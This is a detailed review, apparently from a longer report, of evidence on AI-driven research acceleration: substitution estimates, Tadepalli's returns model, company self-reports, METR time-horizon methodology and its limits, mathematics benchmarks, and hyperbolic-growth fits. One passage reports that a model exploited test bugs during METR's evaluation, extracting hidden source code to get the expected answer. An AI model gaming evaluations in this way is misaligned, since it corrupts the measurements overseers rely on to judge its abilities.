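Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company should shift its spending heavily towards computing if experiments can easily replace researchers, but hardly change the mix if it needs both in fixed proportions. Counting all research computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that the two replace each other easily. Counting only experiments near the size of the largest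 models, they estimated −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that the two can't replace each other at all.

The results give opposite answers depending on which experiments count, so we can learn little from them together, even though each looks precise. A larger dataset of the same kind might not help. Answering the question would require finding or creating situations in which the number of researchers and the amount of computing power change separately, for instance by randomly assigning different computing budgets to similar teams.

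### From task lengths to automated research

All the estimates so far concern efficiency. In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion also requires that the share of research tasks AI can do grow fast enough. He estimates the two returns separately.

His efficiency return is the 1.07 in the first table. Doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and it needs to become only twice as efficient to supply the research for the next doubling. In the model, reducing the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion.

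The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research, or of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He orders research tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none of the longer ones. The share of research left to humans is then the share of working hours spent on longer tasks.

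How this share shrinks depends on how working hours are distributed across tasks of different lengths. He assumes that this distribution is Pareto for tasks longer than four hours, so the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), and every doubling of T reduces the share by the same factor. Fitting the curve to METR's tasks gives a k of 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to humans. If humans had 100 hours of work left, they would have 40 after one doubling, 16 after two and about 6.5 after three.

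On METR's data, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of that growth to software, because some of it came from larger training runs, which wouldn't continue with fixed hardware. Software alone would give about 1.3 doublings a year, enough to cut the human share of research by roughly 70 per cent annually.

The capability return compares the speed of this decline with the growth of research input:

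r_C = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R)

Here s is software's share of the growth in time horizons, and g_h and g_R are the growth rates of the time horizon and of research input. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61 in the main estimate. The result is 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling on research output about elevenfold, by reducing the human share of the work to about 40 per cent of its previous level.

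This estimate is much less secure than the gap between 3.45 and 1 suggests. The fit uses only 15 tasks, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can take months. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite take eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured completion times. The result also depends heavily on where the tail begins. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than two hours, k falls from 1.31 to 0.73, and with tasks longer than one hour it falls to 0.52. At 0.52, each doubling of the time horizon would automate only about 30 per cent of the remaining work.

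With a Pareto distribution, k should be about the same for each starting point. The values may differ because the distribution has another shape, or because METR's suite lacks very long tasks, which makes them look rarer than they are. METR also chose these tasks to test AI systems, not to represent the work of AI researchers. Most have a clear goal and automatic scoring, which many research projects lack.

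The capability return would still be about 1.4 if k were 0.52 and everything else stayed the same. But if human tasks also had no substitutes (σ = 0), it would be only 0.54. Tadepalli concludes that capability is probably improving fast enough. This is plausible, but it assumes that a curve fitted to tasks of less than a day also holds for tasks that take weeks or months.

### What a 49 per cent result means

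Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to see how these uncertainties combine. In each one, he drew random values for the growth of efficiency, research input and time horizons, for software's share of time-horizon growth, and for k and σ.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
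| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49 per cent in the first row depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for his simulations to cover the published evidence, and he explicitly rejects reading it as the chance of an intelligence explosion. For example, leaving out Gundlach and colleagues' low, scale-independent estimate of efficiency growth would raise his central efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26. The return would then exceed 1 in roughly 70 per cent of simulations, up from 56 per cent. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research input would lower the central return to 0.8.

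The simulations are also limited by what their model leaves out. The model doesn't include the computing power used in experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, so it omits the possibility that such judgement could drive an explosion. Because the model always leaves some work for humans, it cannot describe what happens after full automation.

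A more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold research back. The efficiency return is lower than the capability return in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency growth is also the main source of uncertainty about the result. Knowing it would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

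Even this result depends on which periods the data cover. The main measure of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022, so Tadepalli divides progress in one period by research growth in a partly different one. The result, 1.07, is so close to the threshold that this mismatch could easily change the conclusion.

### What AI companies report

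AI companies can observe how much AI speeds up their own research, although they choose what to measure and publish. Almost all the figures below are self-reported. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and Chan and colleagues collect them from company publications and a METR survey.

| Measure | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | From low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic |
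| Merged lines of code per engineer per day | About 8 times as many, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research and development work AI completes with only high-level human supervision | From 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI | About 4-fold | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview |
| Productivity gain from AI | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | Technical workers in a METR survey |
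| Share of research computing power used to run coding models internally | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |

These figures show that AI has quickly taken on a large amount of work, but they don't measure how much faster AI itself is improving. Engineers can merge eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially if AI writes longer programs or they use it for projects they would otherwise have skipped.

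Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent comes closest to measuring the share of research that AI has automated. Tadepalli explains that the company divided its work on AI models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published the totals but not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which kinds of research remain to be automated.

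Even if the figure is accurate, it alone implies only a modest speedup. If AI took over 26 per cent of the hours in a project and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps people with the remaining work, or smaller if staff spend time checking the AI's work or waiting for experiments.

OpenAI's figure mainly measures how much the company uses AI. A share that grows a hundredfold must have started at 1 per cent or less, so we can infer little about the current level from that growth. OpenAI also published a report on research acceleration in 2026. According to Willison (2026), it charts the rapid spread of coding agents among the company's researchers, and he thinks nearly everyone else in software had the same experience that year. The spread of these agents is good evidence that researchers find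 them useful, but not that discoveries are coming faster.

Randomised trials would be more convincing than self-reports, but they are difficult to run. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The trial produced usable times for 246 tasks. METR tried again later that year with 57 developers, but reported that the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their time reports were unreliable. As AI becomes more useful, it may get harder to find people willing to risk doing their most important work without it.

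The kind of research that AI speeds up matters too. Developers report that in their own tests, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but the models often fail at complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

This uneven ability can produce a temporary acceleration, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a "growth spurt". If training a model involves two equally costly processes, and AI keeps making one cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost can never fall by more than half. Progress would at first look like the start of an explosion and then stall. Measurements of research acceleration therefore need to include tasks that are difficult for AI, not just those on which it is improving fastest.

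### How strong is the feedback now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines the available figures to estimate how much AI would have to help its own development for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Tripling efficiency again would therefore require three times as much research effort. They also estimate that tripling efficiency raises AI's score on the index by about 7 points. If each point raised research productivity by about 15 per cent, 7 points would raise it nearly threefold, so each tripling of efficiency would add about enough productivity to produce the next.

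Cunningham and colleagues use companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers to estimate that each point has actually raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. At that rate, seven points raise productivity only about 1.8-fold. Progress would slow without more people or computers, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it has been getting stronger.

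This is a rough calculation, and its conclusion depends on r. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would be a gain of about 8 per cent for each point, and the current 9 per cent would already exceed it. The estimate of 9 per cent could also be too high, since engineers who write code four times as fast don't necessarily do research four times as fast. In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

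Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reached a similar view in September 2026. Using only existing evidence, they think that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their case that AI could overcome diminishing returns relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, and they consider the evidence on computing power mixed. They say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

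Another check on the 9 per cent figure uses a method suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies the effect of a one-point improvement by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older estimates imply that one point is equivalent to about 16 to 35 per cent more computing power for running them. If that share were a tenth, each extra point would raise total research effort by only about 1.5 to 3 per cent. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, the share would have to be at least half, and perhaps more than 100 per cent.

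This check suggests the current feedback may be weaker than the companies' reports imply. However, the estimates of what a one-point improvement is worth come from a 2023 study of much older models. The check also assumes that companies divide their research budgets well. They might be spending too little on AI researchers, especially if the models have recently become much more useful, and their spending would then understate what AI contributes.

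The companies haven't published how much of their research spending goes on running AI researchers. OpenAI's hundredfold increase could mean that coding models went from using 0.1 to 10 per cent of its research computing power, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. If computing power makes up two thirds of research spending, AI labour would account for about 7 per cent of the total in the first case and 33 per cent in the second. Each additional point on the index would then raise research effort by 1 to 2 per cent in the first case and 5 to 10 per cent in the second. Both ranges are below the 15 per cent threshold, but on the most favourable estimate, the second case would reach it if AI labour's share of spending grew by only about half.

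## How long and how hard are the tasks that AI can now complete?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of whether AI can complete harder tasks. Tadepalli used it to estimate how much research AI could automate.

### From human timings to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to about 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. A computer scores every task.

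Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average were timed doing most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They set the length of each timed task to the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

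Each AI model, with a scaffold that let it use tools, then tried each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve relating success to task length:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. In the data, the 80 per cent horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50 per cent horizons.

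The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fit a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in h. For leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's will still be roughly right.

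### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table combines the estimates from Time Horizon 1.1 with two later ones.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
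| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for Mythos Preview, which it relays from a report by The Decoder.

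In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

How fast the horizon doubles depends on the starting year and on the tasks.

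| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns. The other differences come mainly from the choice of tasks. GPT-4's horizon is 35 per cent shorter on the new suite than on the old one, and GPT-5's is 55 per cent longer. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one, although most of the tasks were the same.

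In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent success at a longer task length, so the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The correction has little effect on the trend. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by 20 per cent and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would be only about 5 per cent longer.

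### Why the measurements become unreliable near sixteen hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on what the model can do. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

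The shape of the logistic curve depends partly on very easy tasks, which have nothing to do with the model's limits. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and there are too few long tasks to constrain its far end. The next table shows how much other reasonable choices matter for the same model.

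| How METR calculated Opus 4.6's horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Leaving out the public tasks matters because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a few long ones about improving program performance. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. The adjustment for errors is needed because the time one person takes is often a poor guide to a task's typical length. METR found that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. When recorded lengths contain such errors, the longest are more likely to be overestimates. METR regards the size of this adjustment as very uncertain.

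The highest and lowest results in the table differ by a factor of 2.25, which is about five months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. An error of that size is serious when comparing two models released within a few months of each other, but small relative to a seven-year trend.

Critics have stressed the point about short periods. *How to game the METR plot* observes that nearly all progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Both criticisms are fair, though overlapping intervals exaggerate the uncertainty in comparing two models that attempt the same tasks. Horizons have certainly grown by orders of magnitude since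 2019. It is much less certain that their growth sped up in early 2026, and Lee thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

An error that grows with task length could also distort the long-run slope. Suppose the one-hour tasks really take an hour but the "16-hour" tasks take only eight. A model that goes from the first group to the second has doubled its horizon three times instead of four. METR can't rule this out because it has few human timings for its longest tasks. In a note for METR, Kwa credits this worry to his colleague Tom Cunningham and accepts that it could affect estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

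Longer tasks would help, but timing ten people on a single 100-hour task would take 1,000 hours, about 40 per cent of the human working time that went into the original study. Stronger models can also distort the measurements by exploiting bugs in the tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model did this more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

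METR has since put more weight on other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, which included competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, was published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

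### How long the AI itself takes

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model works on it. According to METR's tracker, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code faster, look up less and often get a program right without repeated attempts. METR doesn't publish exact times, which vary with the company running the model. An agent four times as fast as a person would finish a 12-hour task in three hours.

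An AI system can also work for much longer than its horizon. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours on a workplace chat app resembling Slack. The longest horizon METR had then measured for a Claude model was about five hours. The two figures are compatible because one successful project doesn't establish how often a model succeeds. A long run also isn't necessarily a long task in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

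AI companies now use this kind of parallel work on a large scale. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, its researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day in October 2026, 11 times as much as in May. This figure could rise even if the agents never became able to do harder tasks.

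### Does a longer task have to be harder?

Ord has proposed a simple explanation of why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. In his model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of the work, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a horizon of four hours completes half of the four-hour tasks, a quarter of the eight-hour tasks and a sixteenth of the 16-hour tasks. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, it needs tasks of about 77 minutes (4 hours times 0.322).

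If this is right, an eight-hour task is just two four-hour tasks in a row, and it is harder only because the agent has more chances to fail. An agent could then double its horizon from four hours to eight by cutting its failure rate from about 16 per cent per hour to about 8 per cent, without gaining any new ability.

Gus Hamilton tested this idea with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. He found that the rate falls for every model, and Ord accepted the correction. In METR's comparison, the Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve. The next table shows all three curves' predictions for an agent with a four-hour horizon. The Weibull column uses a typical exponent of 0.6, and the logistic column assumes an 80 per cent horizon one fifth as long as the 50 per cent horizon.

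| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 hours | 13 hours | 14 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 69 seconds |

The predictions for the 99 per cent horizon differ by a factor of about 17. Kwa estimates that to measure it, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost all free of errors. So nobody knows how long a task AI can complete with the reliability that much paid work requires.

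OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on real research that offer a rough check on Ord's model. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight. By October, those rates had risen to 46 and 35 per cent. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so the agents should have completed about 5 per cent of the longer tasks in March and about 21 per cent in October. They did much better than that in both months.

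One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose agents have an 85 per cent chance of completing each task in one half of a set of three-hour tasks and a 7 per cent chance for each task in the other half, so they complete 46 per cent overall. If every task doubles in length and the failure rate per hour stays constant within each half, they complete 36 per cent, close to OpenAI's figure. Ord's explanation could therefore hold for each kind of task even if it doesn't fit the average.

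METR found direct evidence of such differences in GPT-5's results. The model had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original suite. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A fast, cheap agent can retry tasks, but how much this helps depends on whether it fails at random or always on the same tasks. If it has a 20 per cent chance of completing each task, four independent attempts raise its chance of at least one success on a task to 59 per cent. If it always completes a fifth of the tasks and never completes the others, it still completes only 20 per cent after four attempts at each. The time horizon is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish an unreliable agent from one that lacks a necessary ability.

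Differences between fields are larger still. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model could do it, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

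In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of their difficulty. The evidence supports him if a task's difficulty is supposed to be the same for every solver. METR makes a weaker claim. Across its suite, models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and Kwa and colleagues found that task length accounts for most of the variation in average success. Length predicts difficulty well across a large, varied group of software tasks but poorly for an individual task.

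The measured horizon also depends on whose time is used. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If METR had timed only maintainers, its horizons might have been several times shorter. The doubling time would be the same if the ratio of contractors' times to maintainers' times didn't change with task length.

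### Benchmark tasks and real research

Tasks with automatic scoring may suit AI unusually well, since developers can train models on anything a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

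In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Others infer horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

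Part of this gap probably comes from whose speed the companies use to estimate how long tasks take. If they use that of their own specialists, METR's factor of 5 to 18 would reduce the gap to between 2 and 8. The rest plausibly comes from the messiness of real work. OpenAI's agents completed 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

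Progress at lower success rates looks faster. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, while in March they had completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks. The task length at which they succeed 23 per cent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may have come from researchers learning to delegate more suitable tasks, so the figures may overstate the agents' progress. Agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time may be improving much faster than their ability to complete short ones reliably.

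### Solved and unsolved mathematics

Mathematics provides a second way to rank problems, by how much expertise they need and whether anyone has solved them. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set, consists of problems at the level of professional research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. By then Epoch had corrected the set and cut it to 43 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can explain at most a small part of the rise.

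Before its release, GPT-6 Astra also attempted 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and, in runs with a fixed budget, solved two (about 3 per cent). Its near-perfect score on Tier 4 therefore gave little indication of how it would do on unsolved problems. Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author knows and a computer can check. Open problems are those that remain after mathematicians have solved the ones they could with known methods, and some may have no proof of a reasonable length.

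The result also depends on the budget, and two successes in 68 attempts leave a wide margin of error. More recent reports describe much greater achievements. Rodriguez says AI has helped settle a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for 87 years. In November 2026, TheZvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If mathematicians confirm that it proves the right statement, AI has helped solve one of the hardest problems ever posed.

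Such successes still don't replace the Erdős result, because people publicise the problems AI solves and seldom count the ones it fails, whereas the Erdős runs measured a success rate on a fixed list of problems. Repeating those runs with newer models, on a fixed list and budget, would show how fast AI is improving at problems people haven't solved, which no test with known answers can do.

### The same progress on different scales

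Time horizons have risen exponentially, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in roughly a straight line, by about 15 points a year since 2024. Both trends largely reflect the same progress. Naam reports that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days.

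In METR's formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β, where h is the model's time horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. If β is 1, each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds on every task. On the logarithmic Elo scale in chess, doubling the odds corresponds to a gain of about 120 points. A model whose horizon doubles at regular intervals is therefore like a chess program that gains about 120 Elo points at each interval, with tasks as its opponents.

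The table follows a model with β at 1 whose horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

| Month | Time horizon | Points gained on the index | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 6% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 10 | 20% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 20 | 50% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 30 | 80% |
| 32 | 256 hours | 40 | 94% |

All three columns show the same progress by the model, but the horizon grows exponentially, the index grows linearly and the success rate follows an S-curve. Likewise, the rise in FrontierMath scores from 5 to 97.6 per cent is both a gain of 93 percentage points and a roughly 770-fold increase in the odds of success. A percentage must level off near 100, so a flattening score doesn't by itself mean that AI has stopped improving.

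A trend that has been straight on the index can still change slope, and the change would appear on the other scales too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If five points still equalled one doubling of the horizon, the doubling time would have fallen by almost half. However, Naam attributes much of the public acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

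The claim that difficulty rises faster than AI improves has a serious problem, because the result depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. Suppose again that the horizon doubles every four months. If tasks of one, two, three and four hours are treated as equal steps in difficulty, the steps take 4, 2.3 and 1.7 months, so AI appears to improve faster than difficulty rises. If tasks of 2, 4, 16 and 256 hours are treated as equal steps, they take 4, 8 and 16 months, so difficulty appears to rise faster. With tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, each step takes four months, and neither appears faster. The three cases use the same data and differ only in the assumption about how much harder one task is than another.

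Comparing how fast problems get harder with how fast AI improves requires measuring difficulty and ability in the same unit. For an intelligence explosion, that unit is research effort, which a time horizon doesn't measure directly. Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Converting horizons into a research speedup would also require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work.

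METR's "expenditure horizon" compares people and AI in dollars. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At smaller budgets, the AI achieves more. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements.

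METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make the training 1 per cent faster, and that most of this time goes into ideas that fail. Six AI models then tried to improve on one of the latest records, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

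These figures are rough because the cost of the human work is based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. But unlike METR's other tasks, the speedrun gets harder with each new record. If METR repeated the test as the record fell, it could compare the rising cost of another 1 per cent improvement with how much newer models improve the record for the same money.

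## Do the data show hyperbolic growth?

The time horizon of leading AI models has doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time in this way, and it would also imply a date by which AI can complete software tasks of any length. But a single improvement in how developers train models could shorten the doubling time without implying such a date. Several people have fitted curves to METR's data to find out which is happening.

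### Why the date is so fragile

If the horizon follows C/(T − t)^q, it doubles each time (T − t)^q halves. The next doubling therefore takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/q) of the time left before T, so dividing the current doubling time by this fraction gives the time left.

| q | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time left if the horizon now doubles in 3 months | In 4 months | In 6 months |
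|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 0.79 | 15 months | 19 months | 29 months |
| 5 | 0.87 | 23 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| 10 | 0.93 | 45 months | 60 months | 90 months |

All these curves have a singularity, but the dates range from six months to seven and a half years away. The feedback exponent is p = 1 + 1/q, so the last row corresponds to the earlier example with p = 1.1.

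Researchers would have to estimate q from how quickly the doubling time shortens. To distinguish a q of 5 from a q of 10, they would have to determine whether each doubling takes 13 per cent or 7 per cent less time than the one before. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 alone differ by a factor of 2.25, more than one doubling, depending on the method.

One can also estimate T without knowing q, because the doubling time of a hyperbola shrinks in proportion to the time left before the singularity. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four over three years, the singularity would be four years away. It would be 2.25 years away if the doubling time fell from seven months to three, and six years away if it fell from six months to four. An error of one month in either doubling time therefore moves the date by about two years.

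### A singularity forecast for November 2025

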